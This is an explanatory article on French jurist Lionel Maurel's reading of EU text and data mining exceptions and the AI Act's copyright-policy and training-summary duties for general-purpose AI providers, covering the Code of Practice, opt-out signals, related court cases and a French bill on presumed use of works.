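# Lionel Maurel on copyright and transparency duties in the EU AI Act

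## Lionel Maurel and the European law on text and data mining

Lionel Maurel is a French jurist and librarian who has written about copyright on the blog S.I.Lex since 2009, under the pseudonym Calimaq. He works as a research engineer in the open research data department of the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. In talks to researchers in 2025 and 2026, he explained how European copyright law applies to training artificial intelligence (AI) and what the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires of companies that build large models. He begins his reading of the Act with older law on the automated analysis of texts, which he had followed for almost ten years.

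### Career and views on copyright

Maurel holds a postgraduate degree in public law and trained as a library curator at Enssib, the French national school for librarians. Leroy-Terquem and Clément (2019), in *S.I.Lex, le blog revisité*, recount how the school's press turned his dissertation into a book on digital libraries in 2008. He was frustrated that the law kept changing after he had signed off the proofs, and a blog suited the subject better. His first post, on 19 February 2009, was an outburst against the Hadopi bill, which targeted illegal downloading in France. Ten years later he had written nearly 700 posts, all under CC0, a licence by which an author gives work to the public domain before its copyright expires. His pseudonym refers to Callimachus, the poet who compiled the first catalogue of the Library of Alexandria.

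He has also been an activist, and in 2012 he co-founded SavoirsCom1, a collective that defends the knowledge commons, meaning resources such as Wikipedia or free software that a community shares and maintains. A 2019 interview in *L'Europe des auteurs*, a dossier in the French children's book review RLPE, introduces him as a founding member of La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights association.

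Maurel wants to limit copyright, not abolish it. In *Droit d'auteur et création dans l'environnement numérique*, Maurel (2014) called its original aim of letting authors live by their work legitimate, but objected that digital technology had extended its reach. The buyer of a paper book may read it, lend it, give it away or resell it without asking anyone. A computer copies a work into memory whenever someone opens it, so copyright controls even plain reading. He proposed to free the non-commercial sharing of digital works between individuals, legalise remixes, and keep copyright for commercial uses. On those terms, a company that trains a model for sale would still need the author's agreement. In the RLPE interview, he added that he would have found it quite reasonable to make platforms pay an annual fee for the works they carry, as radio stations pay the music society Sacem. His objection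 to that year's European copyright reform was to the automatic filtering of uploads.

### Why mining needs permission or an exception

In *TDM et IA*, Maurel (2025) followed the 2019 EU Copyright Directive in defining text and data mining (TDM) as the automated analysis of digital texts and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. His example was Text2Genome, a project that mapped the human genome by automatically compiling some three million publications. He noted that such mining may conflict with exclusive rights in the works and databases, and that without an exception the miner must negotiate with the rights holders.

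Text and data mining conflicts with copyright because it usually involves copying. Bensamoun and Bouquerel (2020), in *Transposition des exceptions de fouille de textes et de données*, a report to the French advisory council on copyright (CSPLA), describe the work in phases. The miner first collects the material, removes what is unreliable or redundant, and converts the rest into a usable format. An algorithm then analyses it, usually quickly. Afterwards researchers keep the files so that others can verify the result, perhaps decades later. Collecting and preparing the material nearly always produces copies, and keeping or passing on the files can also infringe rights. Bensamoun and Bouquerel asked for a real case of mining without copying and got none. They could offer only a hypothetical program that was set in advance to extract particular items, such as the Latin phrases in a year's newspaper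 articles.

None of the older French exceptions helped much. The private copying exception does not extend to collective use, the exception for transient technical copies excludes databases, and the preservation exception applies only to preserving library and museum collections. In principle, a researcher with a corpus of millions of items therefore had to ask every rightholder for permission.

Many people disputed that premise under the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine". The Conseil national du numérique, a French advisory body on digital policy, argued in 2015 that mining does not differ in kind from the notes scholars have always taken by hand, and that copyright protects the form of a text but leaves the information in it free. Copyright does leave the information free, but mining software works from whole copies, and copyright reserves copying to the rightholder. Bensamoun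 and Bouquerel observe that the European legislator, by writing exceptions for mining, implicitly accepted that it can infringe copyright.

### The French exception that never took effect

According to Maurel, some countries, among them England, Germany and Japan, changed their statutes in the 2010s to allow mining for research. He wrote that courts in other countries, including the United States and China, approved it under fair use, the flexible US defence that allows some uses of protected works without permission. In 2020, before American courts had ruled on generative AI, Bensamoun and Bouquerel were less sure that US law was so permissive. The main support for that view was the 2015 Google Books ruling, in which an appeal court accepted the scanning of library books to make them searchable. Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, told them that the ruling was closely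 tied to its facts and that large American mining projects generally operated under contracts.

France adopted a text and data mining exception in 2016, after what Maurel calls long debates. The government had included the exception in the draft Digital Republic bill it put to public consultation, but dropped it when publishers and research bodies disagreed over it. Members of the National Assembly restored it by amendment against the government's advice. The Senate preferred to leave the matter to contracts between publishers and research institutions, but did not prevail. The law of 7 October 2016 allowed copies from a lawful source for mining "scientific writings" in non-commercial public research. Within weeks, FutureTDM's *Some observations of the French TDM exception* (2016) described the exception's two parts, which had slightly different wording and covered copyright and the separate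 right of database producers.

The text left its practical conditions to decrees, which Maurel notes on his slide never appeared, without giving a reason. Bensamoun and Bouquerel supply a likely one from their interviews. The government sent a draft decree to the Conseil d'État, the body that reviews such texts, which gave an unfavourable opinion. It seems to have objected that EU law did not then permit such an exception, because the 2001 copyright directive set out the exceptions open to member states and mining was not among them. The opinion is secret, so this explanation remains second-hand, but it fits the sequence of events.

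### Articles 3 and 4 of the Copyright Directive

The EU supplied the missing basis on 17 April 2019 with its new Copyright Directive, which contains two TDM exceptions that member states had to write into national law. Article 3 covers scientific research and was in the European Commission's original proposal. Article 4, which allows mining for any purpose, was added late.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
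|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, museums and archives | Anyone, companies included |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose, including commercial ones |
| Lawful access to the works | Necessary | Necessary |
| Can rightholders opt out? | No | Yes |
| Keeping the copies | Allowed for research, including later verification, under secure storage | Allowed only as long as the mining needs them |

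Maurel presents Article 3 as broad, covering every kind of protected object, from texts and images to software and databases. Contract clauses that forbid the mining have no effect, and rightholders receive no compensation. Lawful access can mean a purchase, a subscription or simple availability on the internet. Bensamoun and Bouquerel wanted the French rules to state that neither exception covers material from sites whose obvious purpose is piracy.

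Public researchers can work with private partners under Article 3, although the exception is framed as non-commercial. Bensamoun and Bouquerel recommended withholding the exception from an institution that had promised a company privileged access to the results, such as an early look at findings or an exclusive claim to a patent. A company that mines text and data for itself has to rely on Article 4.

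The exception in Article 4 is broad, but rightholders can opt a work out of it by reserving their rights under Article 4(3). A company may mine a novel that it has lawfully accessed unless the rightholder has reserved the right to mine it, in which case the company must ask for permission. Maurel called this logic unprecedented for an exception, because an exception normally permits a use that the rightholder cannot forbid. Someone who parodies a song, for example, does not need to check whether the composer objects. Maurel noted that the cultural industries still strongly criticised the opt-out logic.

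Bensamoun and Bouquerel took much the same view in a report more attentive to rightholders' interests. They called the provision atypical and thought the mechanism looked more like a limitation on the right than an exception to it. They proposed transposing it as an exception only because the French code has no category of limitation. So critics of copyright such as Maurel are not the only ones who find the provision odd.

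France transposed both articles by ordinance in 2021. Enssib's *Text and data mining* dates the ordinance to 24 November and places it in Article L. 122-5-3 of the intellectual property code, but Maurel's slides link to an earlier copyright ordinance, dated 12 May. With the failure of 2016 in mind, Maurel adds that this time the law needed no implementing decree. Bensamoun and Bouquerel, writing before the transposition, had expected the new exceptions to need one.

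### From mining to AI training

Maurel points out in both of his talks that the Directive never mentions artificial intelligence, but he adds in the first that the text has many links with it. In 2020, Bensamoun and Bouquerel already described the exceptions as a way to feed machine-learning tools, and placed them within the EU's policy on AI. Legislators had not anticipated, however, that generative models would use protected works on a massive scale, according to a report on Vie publique, the French state's public information site.

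Lawyers therefore disagree on whether the exceptions cover the training of such models. In *Intelligence artificielle et publications scientifiques*, on 6 February 2026, Maurel illustrated the dispute with a passage from a legal commentary on a Munich judgment against OpenAI. According to the commentary, the court found that collecting and preparing data may fall within the exception, but that training falls outside it if the model ends up containing a lasting reproduction of the works. Maurel contrasted this with a 2025 English judgment, *Getty v Stability AI*, and noted that a Hungarian court had referred the subject to the Court of Justice of the European Union the same year. If Article 4 covers training, a company may use any lawfully accessible work whose owner has not opted out. Otherwise, the company needs permission or another exception, even if the owner has not opted out.

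The AI Act, which the EU adopted on 13 June 2024, regulates AI according to the risks it poses. Article 53 sets two copyright-related duties for the general-purpose AI provider, a company or body that places on the EU market a model able to do many different tasks, such as a large language model. Article 53(1)(c) requires each provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs (the copyright policy). Article 53(1)(d) requires each provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training (the public summary). France's Ministère de la Culture treats the two requirements as parts of a single transparency obligation. Maurel also groups them, but under compliance with copyright, listing respect for opt-outs and transparency about training data together in brackets.

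### Where Maurel has spoken about the Act

That bracket is most of what Maurel is known to have written about the two duties. It appears on a slide about the Act that he used twice. He first showed it on 15 October 2025, in a training course on text mining and AI for French research staff, at the end of a talk mostly about mining in research and personal data. He used it again in his Lille talk of February 2026, as one of 27 slides, for an audience interested in open science. The slide has three bullet points, on the aim of the Act, the obligations that vary with risk, and the copyright duties. In a note beside them, he tells researchers that the Act does not apply to AI research and development before a system or model reaches the market. For Lille, he added a line on the Act's general timetable, including a postponement to 2027 and the Commission's proposals to amend the text.

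In his earlier statements, Maurel discussed text and data mining but not the AI Act. He analysed the French mining exception on S.I.Lex on 9 November 2016, a month after the law passed. In the 2019 RLPE interview, he named mining for research as a new element of the Directive and said that the French publishers' association opposed it because the association wanted to sell that right.

The evidence is thin, and slides show a speaker's headings but omit most of the reasoning between them. Several of the longer passages in the two decks are quotations from legal commentary, the press and the licensing organisation Creative Commons, and Maurel does not always indicate whether he agrees with them. There is no known recording of either talk, and no known work by him on the negotiations over the Act or on the Code of Practice, the voluntary code for general-purpose AI published in July 2025. S.I.Lex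 may have posts on AI that go further.

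## The duty to keep a copyright policy and respect opt-outs

Maurel's bullet point describes the copyright policy only as respect for opt-outs, but Article 53(1)(c) requires the policy to cover EU copyright law as a whole, and opt-outs "in particular". A company that honoured every opt-out but filled its training set from pirate libraries would still fall short. Maurel also refers to "providers" in general, while the duty binds only those that put general-purpose models on the market. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model does not need a copyright policy under this article.

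### What Article 53(1)(c) requires

Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence must have a copyright policy too. Article 53(2) frees many of them from drawing up technical documentation, but not from the two copyright duties.

The Act leaves the form of the policy open, but the provider must identify opt-outs and comply with them, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". A provider therefore cannot excuse itself by running an old crawler that misses the signals publishers use. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), Recital 105 confirms that mining an opted-out work requires the rightholder's authorisation.

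The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, enforces the duty. Under recital 108, it checks whether a provider has a policy but does not go through the training data work by work. A novelist who suspects that a company copied her book against her opt-out therefore has to sue in a national court under copyright law. A provider that has no policy breaks the Act even if nobody can prove an infringement, but having a sound policy does not guarantee that a provider has respected the copyright in a particular book.

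### Models trained outside the EU

Recital 106 extends the duty to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for its training took place. The stated reason is fair competition, since a company could otherwise gain an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

Copyright, however, is territorial. Whether a copy infringes depends on the law of the country where it is made, so if a company copies a French novel onto servers in Virginia, American law applies. On a strict reading, EU copyright law then doesn't apply to the training, and the company has nothing to comply with through its policy. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, believes the recital creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). His paper *Copyright, the AI Act and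 Extraterritoriality* (2025) examines whether the Act improperly extends beyond Europe's borders.

One can defend the recital as a condition of sale. The EU often sets rules for goods made abroad, and on this view it is only deciding which models may enter its market, not judging the copying in Virginia. The defence would be stronger if the rule were in Article 53 itself, because a recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot create a duty on its own. Article 53 does not mention where a model is trained.

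### How the opt-out entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained neither copyright duty. It regulated AI by its uses and had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added copyright in its negotiating position of June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, but proposed only a transparency duty, which would have required providers of generative models to publish a summary of the protected works they had trained on. The reference to Article 4(3) was added later, in the closed talks between Parliament, the member states and the Commission that led to a political agreement in December 2023, though it is less clear who proposed it.

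The reference matters to the dispute over training that Maurel describes, because the negotiators would have had little reason to require respect for opt-outs from the general mining exception if they thought the exception had no bearing on building models. Recital 105 also states that developers may use text and data mining extensively to retrieve and analyse content. Still, a 2024 regulation does not settle the meaning of a 2019 directive, and the duty would keep some purpose even if the exception covered only the collection of training data and not the training.

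### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice sets out concrete steps for meeting the duty. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote it with comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies, rightholders and academics. Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, co-chaired the group responsible for copyright. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

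Successive drafts weakened rightholders' protection for datasets that a provider obtains from others. The first draft asked providers to make reasonable copyright checks before signing a contract for such data. The third asked only for reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had followed robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a website crawlers may visit. The final version dropped the measure. The text on opt-outs, however, became firmer. The third draft asked for "best efforts" to respect signals other than robots.txt, while the final version includes a commitment to comply with those that meet certain conditions.

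The copyright chapter has a single commitment, to a copyright policy, with five measures:

- The provider writes the policy down in one document, keeps it up to date and makes named people in the organisation responsible for it. The Code encourages it to publish a summary.
- Its crawlers copy only what is lawfully accessible. They do not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and they avoid sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent commercial infringers.
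- Its crawlers identify and obey opt-outs.
- The provider takes technical steps to keep the model from producing infringing copies of its training material, and forbids infringing uses in its terms.
- It names a contact for rightholders and deals with their complaints.

Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that most of the largest American and European model companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first, in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Both companies still have the duty to keep a copyright policy, because the European Commission supervises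 every general-purpose AI provider under Article 53, whether or not it has signed. A non-signatory has to show by other means that its policy is adequate.

### Which signals count as an opt-out

Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive requires an express reservation made "in an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for content on the public web, but does not specify a format. In his Lille slides, Maurel notes that publishers use the opt-out, and links to a standard clause against AI mining from the French publishers' association. It is less certain whether a clause in ordinary language works. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court rejected a photographer's reservation written in plain English in a website's terms because it was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021.

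Signatories to the Code commit to following robots.txt and any later version of it that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, shows to be workable. They also commit to following other protocols that a standards organisation has adopted or that interested parties have generally agreed on in talks run by the EU.

There are many candidates for that second group. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* lists TDMRep and TDM·AI, both designed for opting out under Article 4(3), and broader systems such as C2PA and IPTC PLUS, each with its own vocabulary. A robots.txt file covers only the site it is on, so it doesn't protect a photograph that someone reposts elsewhere, whereas metadata inside the image file stays with the photograph unless someone strips it out. It makes sense, then, that the picture agencies' association CEPIC pressed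 the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata. In *EU Commission seeks views on protocols for TDM rights reservation expression*, the scientific publishers' association STM saw an opportunity for TDMRep.

The Commission opened a consultation in late 2025 to draw up a first list, asking how feasible and how widely used each solution was. CEPIC's *European Commission launches consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols* reported that the Commission extended the deadline from 9 to 23 January 2026. A workshop followed on 2 June. CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) indicates that the Commission had published a summary of the discussion by 10 June. The Commission has not yet published the list, which it plans to review at least every two years.

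The Commission has also looked into a central registry of opt-outs, which would identify works by their digital fingerprints. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the study behind the idea found that this technology could help even when people share, reformat or rename the content. A compulsory registry would conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which does not let states make an author's rights depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission therefore describes the registry as complementary.

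On 30 October 2026, while the EU was still discussing its list, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a signal proposed by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Under the existing system, a site that wants to keep out of AI training has to name each company's crawler in robots.txt and add new ones as they appear. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes keeping the file's syntax but replacing the crawler's name with a general label for the purpose of the crawling, so that a few lines can refuse training to everyone who honours the label.

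Cooper points out that the proposal has no official standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit such a draft, and that two other drafts are further along. She thinks it may still become the standard in practice because all four companies have committed to support it by 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the step voluntary and says the company will keep its existing crawler controls. The label covers only training, so a newspaper cannot use it to stop a chatbot from fetching an article to answer a reader's question.

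### A crawler meets two pages

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code sends a crawler to collect text for a new model, and a French publisher's robots.txt bars AI crawlers from a novel's opening chapters. The crawler must read the file before fetching the pages, and skip those chapters. If the provider wants them, it must ask the publisher for a licence. If the crawler copies them anyway, the provider breaks its commitment under the Code. The copies also fall outside the general mining exception, so they infringe copyright if they are made in the EU.

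The answer is less clear if the publisher uses TDMRep instead. The Code requires the signatory to follow that protocol only if a standards body has adopted it or it is added to the agreed EU list. But the Code does not define the law, and a court could find TDMRep an appropriate way to opt out before the list exists, so a cautious provider would obey both signals.

The crawler then finds a research article in HAL, the French open archive, under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse a work, even commercially, if they credit the author. Maurel notes that France's research funding agency has adopted this licence for publications from projects it funds. The article carries no opt-out, and the CC BY licence does not count as one. If the general exception covers training, the provider may copy the article without relying on the licence and need not credit the author, because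 the conditions of Creative Commons licences do not apply to uses that an exception already allows. If the exception does not cover training, the provider needs the licence and must find a way to credit one author among millions.

If the archive blocked crawlers with a robots.txt file, this would usually not count as an opt-out under the Directive, because only the rightholder can opt a work out and the archive usually does not own the articles it stores. The Code would still require the signatory's crawler to obey the file. But the provider could take the same article from another site that allowed crawling, and the author's CC BY permission would still apply.

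### Is research outside the Act?

Maurel cites Article 2(8) for his advice that the Act does not apply to research and development. The exclusion applies equally to companies and universities. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it ends once someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service.

Article 2(6), which Maurel does not cite, fits many of his listeners better than Article 2(8). It excludes AI systems and models, including their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exclusion does not end when the system or model is first used. A CNRS laboratory that trains a language model to study medieval charters can rely on Article 2(6) for as long as it uses the model only for research. Under Article 2(8) alone, its position would become doubtful once the model was in service.

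Maurel's advice is therefore right for most laboratories, though the provision he cites is only part of the reason. The advice becomes risky when a laboratory releases a general-purpose model publicly, because research is then no longer the model's sole purpose and the development phase is over. The laboratory may still escape the duty, because the Act defines placing on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity. But free supply can count as commercial, and a laboratory with an industrial partner should not assume that it is exempt. Neither exclusion affects copyright, so the laboratory still needs lawful access and the research exception to copy the charters' modern editions.

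### Does the exception cover training at all?

Maurel had already mentioned the dispute over AI in October 2025, citing a report made to the CSPLA that year. Some of the three court cases on his Lille slide are more relevant to this dispute than others.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce well-known song lyrics almost word for word. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what they prompted, and that the mining exception covered its own use. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as copies in their own right. On her reading, the exception does not cover training the model itself.

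Lawyers differ on how far that goes. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* takes the ruling to mean that the exception can cover training as long as the model does not memorise protected works. The commentary on Maurel's slide suggests the same. This narrower reading fits the facts better, because the lyrics were shown to be in the model and the court did not need to decide about works that were not. The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

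The High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* a week before the Munich case. Maurel presents it as a diverging analysis, but the judgment does not analyse the exception. Getty, a picture agency, had accused Stability AI of training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial for lack of evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The court therefore had no reason to decide whether any exception covered the training. The United Kingdom had in any case left the EU without adopting the 2019 Directive, and its own mining exception is limited to non-commercial research.

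The two courts did disagree about what a trained model contains. The English judge held that the generator was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's photographs, and she later allowed Getty to appeal on that point. The evidence differed too, though, since GEMA had shown a model reproducing whole passages. Maurel's label suits a slide about memorisation, but he put it under a heading about the mining exception.

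The Hungarian reference has moved furthest since Maurel spoke. Like Company, which runs news sites, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot, and in April 2025 a Budapest court put four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two of them on training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges on the case, proposed leaving the two training questions unanswered. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) argues that nothing shows Google trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of press publications, the only kind of use the publisher's right covers.

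Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless writes that the general mining exception permits, as a rule, training on protected works. He accepts that training involves copying, but finds that the wording, context and purpose of the exception cover it. He also concludes that the three conditions EU law places on every copyright exception do not call for a different reading. Under these conditions, an exception must be limited to a special case, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder.

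The permission has limits that closely match the copyright policy. As Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *EuGH-Gutachten*, developers may not use plainly illegal sources or break technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a usual means of opting out. He thinks even a reservation in a site's terms of use could suffice if current crawlers reliably understand it, which would help publishers who rely on a written clause.

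His opinion weakens the broad reading of the Munich judgment, but it does not bind the Court, and he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The judges have begun deliberating, but there is no date for judgment. If they follow his advice in full, they will decide the case on the chatbot's answers without addressing training, and the dispute that Maurel described will continue in the national courts.

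## The duty to publish a summary of training content

Maurel treats transparency about training data as part of the copyright policy, but the Act makes it a separate duty. A provider must publish the summary, using the European Commission's template, but does not have to publish its copyright policy. The summary also covers more than copyright. A company that trained a model only on books from before 1850 would have few copyright questions to settle in its policy but would still have to publish a full summary. Maurel is not known to have commented on the template or on the French bill that followed complaints about it, and others have continued the dispute over how much providers must disclose.

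Alexandra Bensamoun, who co-wrote the 2020 report on mining, ties the two duties together more firmly than Maurel does. In *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024) told the CSPLA that the duties are inseparable, while acknowledging that the Act seems to separate them. Recital 108 mentions both together, and they are the only duties in Article 53(1) without an exemption for open models. There is also a practical reason to link them. If a newspaper's site is missing from a list of sources, readers need to know how the provider handles opt-outs to tell whether the crawler obeyed one or never visited the site.

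Bensamoun and Ferreira therefore wanted providers to state in the template which opt-out signals their crawlers recognise and what checks they make on third-party datasets. The Commission partly followed this proposal by including a field on opt-outs. The duty to have a copyright policy remains legally distinct from the duty to publish a summary, so a provider with an excellent policy but no summary is in breach of the Act.

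### From protected works to all training content

The European Parliament's text of June 2023 covered only protected works, so a company would have had to separate protected from unprotected material. This is hard across billions of web pages that seldom name an owner. The final text does not limit the duty to protected works. Bensamoun and Ferreira point to recital 107, which describes the training data as "including text and data protected by copyright law", words that would be unnecessary if the duty covered only protected works. The summary therefore also concerns people whose personal data ended up in a training set.

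Transparency was among the most debated issues in the last round of talks in December 2023. Under Recital 107 of the final text, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope" instead of technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets and confidential business information. For example, it could list the main datasets and explain the other sources in narrative form.

Emmanuel Maurel, a member of the National Assembly who shares Lionel Maurel's surname, reports in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026) that Bensamoun saw the expression "sufficiently detailed summary" as a mark of lobbying. The European Parliament had already used the expression in June 2023, so any lobbying behind it came before the closed talks.

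### The Commission's template

The AI Office consulted on the template in the summer of 2024 and received more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In January 2025 the AI Office (2025) told stakeholders that the template should be simple and effective and allow a narrative answer. The Commission published the final version on 24 July 2025 and called it a "common minimal baseline", so a provider may disclose more. The table follows the order of the template.

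| Field | What the provider must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Name and contact details, model version, date of release in the EU, any earlier model it builds on | |
| Size and kind of data | For text, images, audio and video: a size band, the types of content, the latest date of collection, the languages | The exact size (the top band for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments) |
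| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, meaning one with more than 3% of the public data of its kind | The names of smaller ones, which it describes in general terms |
| Content licensed from rightholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of content | The licensors, the works and the price |
| Other private datasets | The name, if the dataset is publicly known | Other names, replaced by a general description |
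| Crawled websites | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | All other domains, and the addresses of individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and from which services | The data itself |
| Synthetic data | Whether it trained on AI output, and from which models on the market | The output itself |
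| Processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | The technical workings of its filters |

Small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Pinsent Masons point out that the summary must cover every stage of training, from the initial training on raw text to later adjustments of the model's behaviour. It does not cover articles that a chatbot looks up to answer a question, unless they are also used to train the model.

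The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What an author can learn from a summary

Suppose a novelist has a small website with a few short stories. A large provider has crawled text from a million domains, so it lists the 100,000 that supplied the most. Her site probably isn't among them, but she can't tell from its absence whether the provider collected her stories, because it may leave the other 900,000 domains unnamed. A small firm that had made the same crawl would only have to list 1,000.

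Her publisher's domain may well be on the list, but she would then know only that the provider took something from the site, not whether it took her chapters. Bensamoun and Ferreira note that even if the crawler copied them, the provider may have filtered them out before training. If the provider names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, she can look up the exact pages in the archive's public index, but she still won't know whether the provider filtered them out.

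The form gives the least information about books that a provider obtained in bulk. If the provider licensed e-books from publishers, the novelist learns that the provider has licences for text, but not whether her own publisher granted one. If the provider bought a collection from a data broker, it has to name the collection only if the public already knows of it.

The collection dates may be more useful to her than the list of domains. She can use them to check whether her publisher's opt-out was in place when the crawler visited, and then write to the provider's contact with a specific question. But the summary alone wouldn't be enough to prove in court that the provider had used a particular book.

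The summaries published so far do give only coarse answers. *EU AI Act*, an online dataset that compares them field by field, records size bands, a cut-off date for data collection, and a yes or no for each category of source. No single registry holds the summaries, because each provider publishes its own. For *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found 80 of them and scored each for transparency and usefulness. The lab had already worked with the Mozilla Foundation on *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), which proposes a framework for such assessments.

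The lab found that information was hard to access, vague or incomplete. A provider that skips a required field breaks the Act, but the template may allow vague descriptions of smaller datasets. Low scores therefore result from the Commission's template as well as the companies' conduct. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office is investigating compliance. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

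### How much detail the Act requires

Before the template appeared, some providers told Bensamoun and Ferreira that a list of the main data sources would be enough. They cited the example in recital 107 and its protection of trade secrets. They objected especially to listing the URLs they had crawled. Some also inferred from recital 108 that the summary could not list individual works, since the AI Office does not check compliance work by work.

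Bensamoun and Ferreira rejected each argument. They read recital 107's mention of the main datasets as an example rather than a limit, and they thought recital 108 limited the AI Office's checks but not what a provider must list. They argued that a company could disclose the sources it collected and keep secret how it filtered them and prepared them for training, which they compared to publishing a list of ingredients without the recipe. They answered the objection that such lists would be enormous by saying that companies able to build models with billions of parameters could list billions of web addresses.

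Bensamoun and Ferreira concluded that the Act does not rule out a list of protected works, but they asked for less in their own draft. Providers often don't know the title or owner of what they have crawled, and the two accepted that nobody can require information that does not exist. For material that was neither in the public domain nor under a free licence, they wanted page addresses with the date of collection, plus identifiers such as ISBNs where available. They also accepted that a company's licensing contracts are trade secrets, and asked only whether such contracts existed.

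Their reading of recital 108 is persuasive, because a limit on what a regulator must verify does not restrict what a company must publish. Their reading of the word "summary" is less persuasive. They argue that it refers only to the missing technical information, so the list of sources can still be complete. Emmanuel Maurel, who is at least as sympathetic to rightholders, thinks a summary by definition excludes an exhaustive account of the protected content. Showing that the Act permits a full list does not show that it requires one, and the Commission did not require one.

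The Commission's choice of 10% has a plausible rationale, though Emmanuel Maurel complains that the reasons for it are hard to understand. A few very large sites supply much of the text on the web, so a list ranked by size can account for most of a training set while naming a minority of its sources. Such a list is useful to a researcher who wants to know what kind of material shaped a model. Recital 107 says that the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, but the list does little for an author whose work is on a small site.

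Bensamoun and Ferreira also suggested that, after a summary was published, rightholders and providers could exchange details under confidentiality agreements, or the AI Office could handle complaints and require a provider to prove it had not used the content in question. Providers would not be able to invoke trade secrecy against the Office. Bensamoun and Ferreira doubted, however, that the Office had enough staff to handle complaints from 27 countries.

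### The French bill on presumed use

Three French senators from different parties, Laure Darcos, Agnès Evren and Pierre Ouzoulias, concluded that the template would not let rightholders find out whether providers had used their works. The Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026), a note on their bill, argues that this leaves authors with rights they cannot enforce, because only the providers have the evidence. The senators had first waited for the outcome of government-sponsored talks between rightholders and AI companies, which ended in November 2025 without agreement on a solution.

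The bill would shift the burden of proof. At present, an author who sues has to show that the provider used her book. Under the bill's single article, a civil court would presume that the provider had used it once she produced a clue that made this plausible. The clue could concern how the provider developed or deployed the system, or what the system produces. A chatbot that recites a page of her novel would be an obvious case, and the sponsors also mention output in an author's style. A court might also accept as a clue the appearance of her publisher's domain in a public summary, which would give the summary a use it lacks today. The provider could defeat the presumption by proving that it had not used the book.

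The presumption covers use, not infringement, so a judge would still have to decide whether the use was lawful. The Conseil d'État, which reviewed the bill at the Senate's request, stressed this distinction in an opinion of 19 March 2026 and found no obstacle to the bill in the constitution or EU law. If the EU Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's view that the general mining exception covers training, a provider could admit using the novel and still win, unless the author had opted out or the copy came from an unlawful source. The bill would then most help authors with a clear opt-out.

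Mistral and Afnum, a digital industry trade body, oppose the bill (Satellifacts, *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026). Industry representatives have also warned that some models could leave France, but *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) notes that they gave no example. Their objection about proof has more substance. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, argues that the bill would require the impossible task of proving a negative, multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI.

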